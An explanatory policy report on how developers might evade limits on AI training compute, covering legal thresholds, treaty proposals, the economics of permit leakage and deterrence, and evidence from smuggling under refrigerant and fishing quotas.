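# How limits on AI training compute are circumvented: unregistered runs, distributed training and open-weight releases

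## How limits on training compute work

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have used it to decide which AI developers have special duties. Once training passes a set number of operations, the developer may have to report it, publish a safety plan or test the model for dangerous abilities. Some researchers want much stricter rules, up to an international ban on large training runs. All these rules depend on someone outside the company finding out how much computing it has done, which a developer may be able to prevent.

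### Training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or more. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the computer gives the model a piece of text, compares its guess at what comes next with the actual continuation, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers then adapt the model to follow instructions or work through problems step by step, usually with less computing.

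One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Researchers usually estimate the FLOP used to train a language model with the formula C = 6ND, as Rahman does in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the text is split into. The factor of six is there because, for each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (38 followed by 24 zeros), so the formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

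An auditor can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each, the length of the run and the share of that speed the chips actually reached. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends that developers report both figures, because a large gap between them would suggest an error or a false declaration.

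A few machines cannot reach these totals in a practical amount of time. Computing capacity is usually measured against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia that performs 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. An "H100-equivalent" is that much capacity on any chip. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 8-bit numbers, on which the chip runs faster, and chips that achieve half their top speed. On the same assumptions, those 16 chips would take 200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Reaching it in 100 days would take nearly 12,000 H100s, which would cost about $365 million, not counting buildings and electricity. Training compute for notable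 models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and Erben and colleagues report that this growth now comes mainly from using more chips.

The chips also have to keep exchanging results, since each works on part of the same model or part of the data. Developers therefore prefer to put them in one place, where links carry 400 gigabits a second or more and one team of technicians can maintain them all. Methods for training across distant sites have weakened this constraint, though the largest developers still build very large data centres.

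Erben and colleagues give several reasons for regulators to count compute rather than something else. Larger training runs have consistently produced models that predict text better. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a third party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing the developer's code. Large runs are also expensive, so a rule that applies only to them leaves small firms alone. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can use export controls to deny somebody advanced chips, which very few companies make, but can hardly do the same with an algorithm.

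Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Compute closely tracks how well a model predicts text in pre-training, but it is a much weaker guide to any particular skill. Post-training can add specific skills with relatively little compute, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on it. Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed for a given ability, by a factor of three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse indicator of what a model can do. Erben and colleagues conclude that thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. Some of the proposals below rely on thresholds for much more than that.

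### Four kinds of rule, and two things to register

A **reporting duty** lets a developer train whatever it likes as long as it gives the authorities or the public certain information. A **licence** requirement means the developer needs permission before a run above the threshold, and the authority may refuse or set conditions. A **quota** caps the training compute that one developer, one country or the whole world may use. If the holders can trade their shares of the quota, those shares are permits with a price. A **ban** forbids any run above a given size but does not limit the number of smaller runs.

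Developers have much more to gain from evading some of these rules than others. A developer that evades a reporting duty avoids some paperwork and perhaps some embarrassment, but one that evades a ban or a tight quota gets a model that its law-abiding competitors cannot have. The tighter the quota, the more valuable that model is.

Whatever the rule demands, a government also has to choose whether to register training runs or clusters, which are groups of chips networked to work on one task. A run lasts weeks or months, and the authorities normally learn about it from the company that conducts it, so a list of runs alone relies on the developers' word. A cluster occupies a building and draws a lot of electricity, but knowing where it is does not reveal its use, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one (inference). A list of clusters alone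 therefore shows only where large runs could take place. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, recommends that any rule about models come with a duty to register clusters.

### The thresholds in law

The table gives the main thresholds as they stood in late November 2026, together with the strictest detailed proposal.

| Rule | Threshold | Main requirement | Status |
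|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data | Report the run to the federal government | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; assess and reduce risks | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
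| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework; register the company; report serious incidents | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Proposal by Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval from 10^22 | Register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | No state has adopted it |

The executive order was the only American rule to cover both training runs and clusters. It required reports on runs above 10^26 operations and on clusters above a threshold that Ansari gives as 10^20 operations per second combined with networking above 100 gigabits a second. At 16-bit precision, that is about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times the threshold Scher and colleagues propose. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead.

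Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

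Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026, although amendments in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission can now also inspect models and restrict their access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*; fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. In an early sign of enforcement, Uuk (2026) reported on 24 November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

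Erben and colleagues advised raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because, they argued, the lower figure covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months and found the Commission unwilling to commit to a change. The American thresholds are ten times higher than the European one. Rahman cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put one of the best-known models of 2025 well above the European threshold and below the American ones.

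California's SB 53 requires developers above 10^26 FLOP to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York's law is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the law's compute count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer as well as the original training. The heavier duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must register through a portal that the state opened on 10 November 2026, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that they must submit a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. The portal records companies, and the state will hold no list of their training runs or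 clusters. Illinois has a comparable law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, requires independent audits.

### The strictest proposal

Scher and colleagues also work at MIRI, which holds that an AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone, and they drafted a treaty based on that view. Rahman calls it the most restrictive proposal in the literature on compute governance. It would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training above 10^23. The treaty limits post-training because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and many of those are free to download. They argue that nobody can stop people from using these models, but a treaty might stop large modifications.

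The draft would in effect require a licence for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A state would have to report each run in advance, with all its code and data and an estimate of the FLOP, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve it in writing. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train without asking. The definitions try to close gaps by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. The treaty would also count either the raw number of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer would gain nothing by switching to less precise numbers.

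The rule on clusters supports the rule on runs by requiring states to move every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days, and then to update their register at least every 90 days. Chips would count as one cluster if they stand together, are connected by fast links, or work jointly on a task. The threshold is 16 because few individuals own that many and because a group of that size would need two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 operations. A single unregistered cluster is therefore too slow to be much of a threat, but several working together may not be, and Rahman's paper is largely about that possibility. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because the thresholds would otherwise have to keep falling. It calls its numbers best guesses and concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

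### What no law does yet

As of late November 2026, no known law requires developers to get permission before training a model or caps the compute they may use. The European and American rules in force require notification, publication and safety measures. The European Commission's power to keep a model off the market is the closest thing to a licence, but it applies to sale and use. Enforcement relies on what companies declare. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain, which relies on voluntary testing, all lack an independent technical way to check reported compute or find unreported runs.

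In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the order in effect created an arbitrary licensing regime for releases. It restricted access to models that Anthropic had already trained, but did not limit training or use a compute threshold.

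Governments license the export of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the EU added more chips designed for data centres to its export control list on 20 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update*. These licences control who may buy the hardware but not what the buyer computes on it. So nobody has yet observed how developers behave under a licence, quota or ban on training itself. Much of the evidence about evasion comes from economic and technical models, from the smuggling of chips past export controls, and from other industries that have had quotas for decades.

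### Routes out of a rule

A developer can get around a compute limit by training on chips the authorities know about without declaring the run. It can obtain chips that appear in no register, for instance by smuggling. It can spread one run over many sites, each too small to require registration. It can keep a run under the threshold on paper by dividing it into parts or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), which takes far less compute than training from scratch. It can also download a model whose parameters somebody else has published and build on that, in which case most of the training took place before the rule could apply to the developer.

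## Why a quota creates an incentive to train outside it

All of these routes cost money and carry a risk of discovery, so a developer will take one only if the rule keeps it from something it wants more. Economists have studied this incentive since the late 1960s, mostly for ordinary crime and pollution permits, and most of their reasoning also applies to training compute. One difference from pollution is that a single large training run may do harm that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide cannot.

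### The permit price

Suppose developers start with their most valuable projects, so each extra unit of compute is worth a little less than the one before. The q-th unit is worth 100 − q, and every unit costs 20 in chips, electricity and staff. (The units and the currency are arbitrary.) Developers keep adding compute until the next unit is worth only what it costs, at 80 units.

If a government caps total compute at 40 units, the 40th unit is worth 60 and still costs 20, so a developer would pay up to 40 for the right to use one more. If developers can trade their shares of the quota, the price of a permit settles at 40. If they cannot trade, the gap between value and cost remains, and economists call it the shadow price.

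A developer that trains without a permit saves the permit price of 40 on every unit. A looser cap of 60 would lower that price to 20, and a tighter cap of 20 would raise it to 60, so tightening the cap also raises the reward for ignoring it. Giving the permits away does not remove this incentive, because a developer that uses unlicensed compute can sell the permits it would otherwise have needed and still gain 40 per unit.

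### When cheating pays

Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money some other way. For a training run outside a quota, this means that a developer complies if

G − H ≤ p × F

G is what the unlicensed run is worth to the developer beyond what it could earn within the quota. H is the cost of hiding the run, p is the probability of detection and F is the penalty. If the net gain (G − H) is $100 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to be at least $500 million to deter the run, five times the net gain. At a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least twice the net gain, and at 10%, ten times.

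This assumes that a developer keeps the model even when the authorities catch it. If they confiscate the model before it has earned anything, the developer gains only if it avoids detection, and the condition becomes (1 − p) × G − H ≤ p × F. With a 20% chance of detection and no hiding costs, the penalty must then be four times the gain instead of five, so confiscation does little when detection is unlikely. The length of the run matters more, because a longer run gives inspectors more chances to detect it. A 5% chance of detection each month adds up to about 26% over six months.

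The fines now in law would be far too small to enforce a quota. At a 20% chance of detection, a fine deters cheating only if the gain is less than a fifth of the fine. California's maximum of $1 million would therefore deter only gains below $200,000, which is less than half the price of the 16 H100s in Scher and colleagues' registration threshold. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk €300 million, enough to deter gains of up to €60 million, while a start-up with little turnover would risk €15 million, enough to deter gains of up to €3 million. A developer would be unlikely to spend $365 million on the hardware for a run of 10^26 FLOP unless it expected to gain far more than a few million.

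Legislators wrote these fines to enforce reporting and safety duties, and a company gains little by evading those duties. The EU can also shut a model out of its market, which could cost a large company more than any fine. But a developer that wants the model for its own research, or for a government, would not lose European sales.

A legislature cannot fix this just by raising the fine. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and one that will go bankrupt anyway unless its next model succeeds has little to fear from a larger fine. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a possible remedy, which is to make developers pay a deposit that is returned with interest if their model causes no safety problems within a set period. A government could also use deposits against undeclared runs, but only with developers that come forward to pay.

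*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models enforcement when penalties are limited and offenders can adapt. After the regulator catches and punishes a firm, the firm can pay to redesign its violation, and the regulator must then detect it again. The firm may comply from the start, offend until the regulator recognises the violation, or keep redesigning indefinitely. Better monitoring can stop the indefinite redesigning, but only if the regulator invests more than a threshold amount. Below that threshold, the regulator may do more work and find more violations without reducing the harm. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesigning cheaper. The model covers regulated firms in general, and its results may not fully apply to AI developers. But developers have several ways around a compute limit and could switch when inspectors block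 one, so a modest inspectorate might achieve very little.

A permit market makes the inspectors' job easier in one respect. Because every developer can buy or sell at the same price, each saves the same amount by cheating on one more unit, whatever its own projects are worth. Stranlund and Dhanda (1999) concluded from this that inspectors enforcing tradable pollution permits gain nothing by singling out firms for which cutting emissions is expensive. If developers could not trade, one that valued another unit at 90 would gain 70 by cheating and one that valued it at 45 would gain 25, and inspectors would have to guess which developer stood to gain more. Malik (1990) showed that cheating also changes the permit price, so it affects the firms that obey as well.

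### The leakage rate

How much training happens outside the quota depends on what it costs. Suppose that the u-th unlicensed unit costs 30 + u, including chips, electricity and concealment but not fines. The first costs about 10 more than a legal unit, and each further unit costs more because the easiest sources run out first.

With 40 legal units and u unlicensed ones, the next unit of compute is worth 60 − u. Developers add unlicensed compute until its cost reaches that value:

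60 − u = 30 + u, so u = 15

The total is then 55 units, and the next unit is worth 45. A legal unit costs 20 to supply, so the permit price falls from 40 to 25. The leakage rate is the extra activity outside the rule divided by the reduction inside it. Here the quota cut legal use by 40 units and 15 reappeared elsewhere, so the rate is 15/40, or 37.5%.

Leakage is zero only if the first unlicensed unit costs at least 40 more than a legal one. In the example it costs only 10 more, so the expected fine has to supply the other 30. At a 20% chance of detection, that means a fine of 150 per unit, five times the net gain. Smaller fines stop only some of the leakage:

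| Fine per unlicensed unit (20% chance of detection) | Expected fine | Units outside the quota | Total units | Permit price | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 55 | 25 | 37.5% |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 35 | 12.5% |
| 150 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

When inspectors close one route, compute becomes scarcer, so the permit price rises and the remaining routes become more profitable. However, law-abiding permit holders have good reason to report competitors they suspect, because their 40 permits are worth 1,600 in total if nobody cheats and only 1,000 with the full leakage.

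A stricter cap also causes more leakage. With no fines, any cap below 70 units causes some leakage, and each unit cut below that level reduces total training by only half a unit. A complete ban would leave 35 units of unlicensed training, a leakage rate of about 44%. These figures depend on how quickly unlicensed compute gets more expensive, and measured leakage rates in other industries vary a lot. Training also gets cheaper every year as algorithms improve, which RAND, an American research institute, has tried to model.

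### One run may be enough

A leakage rate of 37.5% would be disappointing for a climate policy, but the policy would still do some good. In the example, total use falls from 80 units to 55, so harm proportional to total use would fall by nearly a third. The harm from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional in this way, because the gas mixes through the atmosphere and its effect does not depend on who emitted it.

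People who want strict limits on training are mostly worried about one very capable model. Suppose such a model takes 12 units. The 15 units outside the quota are harmless if fifteen developers use one each and possibly disastrous if one developer uses them all, but the leakage rate is the same in both cases. A low rate does not guarantee safety either. In a market ten times as large, where a cap cuts legal use from 800 units to 400, 20 unlicensed units would be a leakage rate of only 5% but more than enough for the dangerous run. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, less than 3% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B alone, so a leak that is tiny by industry standards would count as a failure under their treaty.

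For this kind of harm, the more useful measure is the probability that at least one dangerous run gets through. If ten developers try and the authorities have a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Even if the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, it is nearly 10%.

Enforcement also has to stop a run before it finishes, because a developer cannot undo a dangerous model by training less the following year. Under the EU's emissions trading system, by contrast, a power station that exceeds its allowances pays a fine and must also hand over the missing allowances later, which roughly undoes the damage.

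In a simple permit market, trading also lets one developer buy all 40 permits and use them for a single legal run, far above the danger level of 12. A government worried about single runs therefore needs to limit the size of each run, whatever it does about the total.

How much of this applies depends on whether there is a danger level. Nobody knows where it would be, and compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If the risk instead grows gradually with the number of powerful models and the number of people who control them, the total amount of training outside the rule also matters, and reducing it by a third lowers the risk somewhat.

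### Quota, tax or licence

A government could also tax training compute. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares taxes and quotas when the government does not know the exact value of what it is restricting. If it did know, it could get the same result with either. In the example, a tax of 40 per unit reduces use to 40 units, and a cap of 40 units produces a permit price of 40. Now suppose that compute turns out to be more valuable than the government thought, and the q-th unit is worth 120 − q. With the tax, developers use 60 units. With the cap, they still use 40 and the permit price rises to 60.

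Weitzman showed that the advantage of a tax over a quota is approximately

σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the government is about the value of compute, c is how fast the value of an extra unit falls, and b is how fast the harm from an extra unit rises. A tax is better than a quota if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller. Near a danger level, a little more compute does a lot more harm, so b is very large and by this formula a quota is better. Where harm rises steadily with the total, as with carbon dioxide over short periods, b is small and a tax is better.

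Weitzman assumed that everyone obeys. Adding the unlicensed compute from the earlier example, again without fines, gives a less simple picture:

| Value of the q-th unit | Rule | Units outside the rule | Total units | What an evader saves per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − q | Tax of 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 − q | Cap of 40 | 15 | 55 | 25 |
| 120 − q | Tax of 40 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 120 − q | Cap of 40 | 25 | 65 | 35 |

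Under the tax, a legal unit costs 60, so developers use unlicensed compute until the next unlicensed unit would also cost 60, which happens at 30 units. They buy the rest legally, so total compute is as low as it would be without cheating. The government loses most of its revenue, but the tax still works if the only goal is to limit total compute. However, 30 units are hidden, compared with 15 under the cap, because cheating lowers the permit price but not the tax. The tax is therefore the worse choice for anyone worried about a single secret run.

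A licence works differently, because the authority judges each run separately and can approve as many as it likes. A developer that expects approval avoids only paperwork and delay by training without a licence, while one that expects a refusal gains the whole value of the run. The incentive to evade is therefore strongest for the developers that the authority considers unsafe. However, licences let the authority set conditions and limit the size of each run, which a tax or a simple quota cannot do.

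If permits are tradable, the government can also use their price to gauge how strong the temptation to cheat is at any moment. A sudden fall in the price might be a sign of cheating, since leakage lowers it from 40 to 25 in the example, though better algorithms could also lower it by reducing demand for compute. Licences and untradable quotas create a temptation too, but they have no market price to measure it by.

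### False accusations and countries that stay out

Inspectors sometimes accuse the innocent, and this weakens deterrence as well as being unfair. Suppose that an honest developer has a probability f of being punished by mistake. It then risks f × F even if it obeys, so obeying is less attractive, and the condition for compliance becomes

G − H ≤ (p − f) × F

If inspectors catch 20% of cheats and wrongly punish 5% of honest developers, the penalty has to be about 6.7 times the net gain from cheating to deter it, compared with five times if they never punished honest developers.

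False alarms also use up inspectors' time. If 10 of 1,000 registered clusters were running something illegal, a monitoring system that flagged 90% of those 10 and 5% of the rest would flag 9 violators and about 50 compliant clusters. Roughly 85% of the investigations would be wasted. Jin and colleagues find that when too few people are available to review what an AI system flags, the system's false positive rate matters as much as how intensively it looks for violations.

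Heavy penalties can also discourage countries from joining an international agreement. If the net gain from an unlicensed run is $1 billion, the penalty must be about $6.7 billion at the error rates above. A country that never cheats can then expect to lose 5% of that, or about $330 million, through mistakes. It may also worry about being penalized for a company that it failed to control. A country will not join if these risks outweigh the benefits of membership. The countries most likely to cheat have the most reason to stay out, because the penalties do not apply to non-members. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found a similar problem in treaties that no higher authority can enforce. Either few countries join, or many do and the treaty achieves little more than they would have done without it.

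Countries outside the agreement can seriously weaken it. If a non-party offered unlimited compute at a price of 30, including the cost of moving there, developers in the worked example would train 30 units abroad. The leakage rate would be 75%, and the permit price would fall to 10 because nobody would pay more for a permit when they could leave instead. More accurate inspections would reduce the risk of joining and bigger fines would increase it, but neither would affect developers that had already left.

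### Two proposals for AI permits

Bornstein and Bedi have proposed a cap-and-trade system for AI that would cover only inference. They mainly want to reduce emissions and help small companies and academics compete, and they think a general cap on compute for development would be harsh and unrealistic. Each year a company would receive free allowances for electric power used in inference. To set the amount, the authority would multiply the company's FLOP by a benchmark for watts per FLOP and then by an "assistance factor", which could, for example, favour clean energy. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later.

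This scheme mainly rewards efficiency and hardly limits compute. If the assistance factor is 1, a company that exactly meets the benchmark gets enough allowances for all the FLOP it already uses. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall over time and reduce the total number of FLOP, but by their formula, the total would fall only if the benchmark fell faster than the power that companies actually need per FLOP.

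Their mathematical model concerns one company that chooses how many FLOP (x) to use. More FLOP improve its model, with diminishing returns, and each costs an amount a. Without the scheme, the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), where k describes how quickly the returns diminish. If allowances cost b per FLOP, the best choice becomes x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller. For example, if k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company reduces its compute from 10 units to about 7.1. The formula does not include the number of allowances the company receives, which confirms the earlier point that it weighs the price of an allowance for every FLOP even if it received them all for free.

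Bornstein and Bedi also show that a company with enough allowances ends up better off than it would be without the scheme, because it can sell those it does not need. With the same numbers, this happens when a company receives more than about 8.3 units. But the model treats the allowance price as fixed and assumes that there is always a buyer. If every company were identical and received 8.3 units, all of them would want to sell. The price would drop until each used its full allowance, and they would all be slightly worse off than without the scheme.

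The model assumes that every company participates and stays within its limit. It includes no chance of detection and no penalty, although the proposal calls for harsh penalties. Bornstein and Bedi discuss companies that might move abroad, which they call "AI leakage", and propose free allowances to counter it. These could work if a company lost them by leaving. But they would not stop a company from staying, keeping its allowances and also using undeclared compute, which it would do whenever an undeclared FLOP cost less than a + b.

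The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, proposes permits for hardware. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI development. Under its recommended course of action, Plan A, governments would cap the production of computing hardware and robots, sell tradable permits to the highest bidders and give the proceeds to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, production could still grow fourfold each year, and the American cap in 2032 would be 80 million robots and computing capacity equivalent to 5 billion H100s. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, describes a tighter limit of one doubling a year. In the scenario, a permit for one robot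 costs around $200,000, which the LessWrong reviewer thinks is too low given how fast the economy is growing.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that a permit requirement might be harder to evade than a tax on what a company already owns, because the company would need the permit before it could build the hardware. They expect this especially if governments closely monitor the special economic zones where the industry would operate. They also warn that taxing capital without international cooperation would probably lead to tax havens. But their paper surveys ways to share the income from AI, and its model does not include detection or hidden production, so the claim about evasion is plausible but untested.

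These permits limit how much hardware exists, not how it is used. Once a company has paid for its chips, it saves nothing on permits by training secretly. Its motive would instead be to break the nearly complete pause in AI capabilities that Plan A also includes around 2035. The shadow price of breaking that pause could be enormous, and it would not be visible in any market. Hardware would also be plentiful. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs nearly 12,000 H100s, about one in 400,000 of the chips that the American cap would allow in 2032. So Plan A depends much more on monitoring data centres and making AI research public than on the price of permits.

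The penalty behind the agreement is also unusual, since the United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's computing hardware if the agreement broke down. That is a far larger penalty than any fine, but only if each government believes the other would carry it out. The LessWrong reviewer found this part hard to analyse. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the agreement only makes training practices visible, and that countries then decide what to forbid according to their bargaining power. If so, the compliance condition would differ between countries, since a powerful one could expect a smaller penalty for the same violation.

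The LessWrong reviewer expects setting the caps to be the hardest part to negotiate, because a limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on existing numbers. Consumer hardware is another gap, though Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that no government could secretly use 5 to 10% of the world's computers for training. If production of consumer chips seemed likely to roughly double, Plan A would consider extending cap-and-trade to them or redesigning them so that they could not train AI.

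Larsen and colleagues accept that some cheating may happen, but their main argument is that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the public ones, which would have far more compute. The LessWrong reviewer is uneasy about this because it relies on guesses about how much compute a secret project would need. Publishing all algorithms would also help such a project, since it could use the best methods without discovering them. The argument works if a secret model is dangerous only when it is ahead of everyone else's. Scher and colleagues believe that any model above a certain level is dangerous, in which case a secret project could be dangerous even if it were behind the public ones.

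## What happened under quotas on other goods

No government has capped training compute yet, but governments have capped refrigerant gases, fish catches and air pollution for decades, and researchers have tried to measure how much production, fishing and pollution took place outside the caps. Their estimates are often rough because the people who know the true figures have good reason to hide them.

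### Refrigerant gases

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required industrial countries to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010. Demand continued after the ban because about 80 million older American cars had air conditioners that ran on a CFC. According to Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling*, a pound of the chemical that cost less than $2 in India or Mexico sold for $13 to $20 on the American black market.

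Much of the gas came through ordinary customs posts under false papers. One early method, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026), was to declare new gas as recycled, which traders could still import. (The agency is a British campaign group that has investigated the trade since the mid-1990s.)

Estimates of the volume of smuggled CFCs differ by a factor of almost two. Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South* gives 20,000 tons a year, or about 20% of world production. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, by EFCTC, which represents European producers of these gases, puts the mid-1990s trade as high as 38,000 tons, or 20% of legal trade. The magazine Down To Earth reported in *The ozone piracy* that smugglers were meeting as much as 30% of the shrinking American demand.

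The treaty's members did not agree on a system of import and export licences until 1997, and the agency criticised this delay in *Unfinished Business*. Police and customs also broke up smuggling rings, such as one around the port of Miami. The black market moved to developing countries as their cuts began in 1999, and in 2006 the UN's environment programme estimated that up to 14,000 tonnes a year were smuggled there. The treaty barred members from trading these gases with non-members, and eventually every country joined.

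Even so, factories in China later illegally made and used another gas, CFC-11. The agency's *Illegal trade in refrigerants* puts the resulting emissions at 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes between 2012 and 2019. Scientists noticed because they measure the gas in the atmosphere, and its concentration had started to fall more slowly than expected.

The European Union had a similar problem with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but are strong greenhouse gases. Since 2015 an EU quota has limited how much companies may sell, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Distributors paid at least ten times as much for HFCs in 2025 as in 2014. Companies can buy quota from each other, and in mid-2025 it cost an average of €16 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about €62 for a kilo of R-404A, a common supermarket refrigerant. Yet Italian traders whom the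 agency suspected of smuggling offered its investigators new R-404A for an average of €38 a kilo, much less than the quota alone would have cost.

In *We expose illegal refrigerant trade in Europe*, the agency estimated that illegal HFCs equalled 20 to 30% of legal trade, or up to 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. It conceded that nobody could measure the trade accurately. EFCTC, whose members lose sales to smugglers, estimated 15 million tonnes in *The Biggest Black Market You've Never Heard Of* (2020). It counted as smuggled any growth in Chinese exports to the EU's neighbours that normal demand could not explain. The agency had earlier compared customs records with the quota and found 16.3 million tonnes of excess imports in 2018. The quota that year was 101.2 million tonnes, 37% below its starting level, which implies a cut of about 59 million tonnes. If all the excess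 was illegal, it offset about 27% of the cut, which is the leakage rate.

Seizures account for very little of this. A worldwide customs operation seized a record 345 tonnes of HFCs and ozone-depleting gases in 2024. Even if all of it had been R-404A, that would be only 1.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Illegal HFCs are hard to detect partly because an importer has to show that it has quota only when the gas enters the EU. After that, legal and illegal cylinders look the same. In a 2019 survey of car repair shops in the German state of Hessen, about 25% of one common HFC was illegal, and 68% of respondents did not know whether quota covered the gas they bought. Many smugglers are licensed traders who import more than their quota, which an agency campaigner told TRT World was "so hard to prove".

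New EU rules in 2024 required customs offices to check quotas in real time, but by February 2026 Belgium may have been the only country to have connected its customs system. The rules also required national governments to set maximum fines of at least five times the value of the gas. If a smuggler gains the full value of the gas, a fine that size deters smuggling only if the chance of detection is at least 20%. The quota will fall from about 43 to 22 million tonnes in 2027, which will probably make smuggling more profitable.

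### Fish

Agnew, Pearce and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing*, made the first worldwide estimate of illegal and unreported catches. They collected upper and lower estimates for 292 fisheries from inspections, trade records, stock surveys and expert opinion. They put the illegal and unreported catch in these fisheries at 13 to 31% of the reported catch, with a mean of 18%. The fisheries made up only 46% of the reported world catch, so the team scaled the result up to a worldwide total of 11 to 26 million tonnes a year. More than half of that total therefore rests on the assumption that the other fisheries were similar. The figures also cover offences such as fishing without a licence, so they do not measure the effect of quotas alone.

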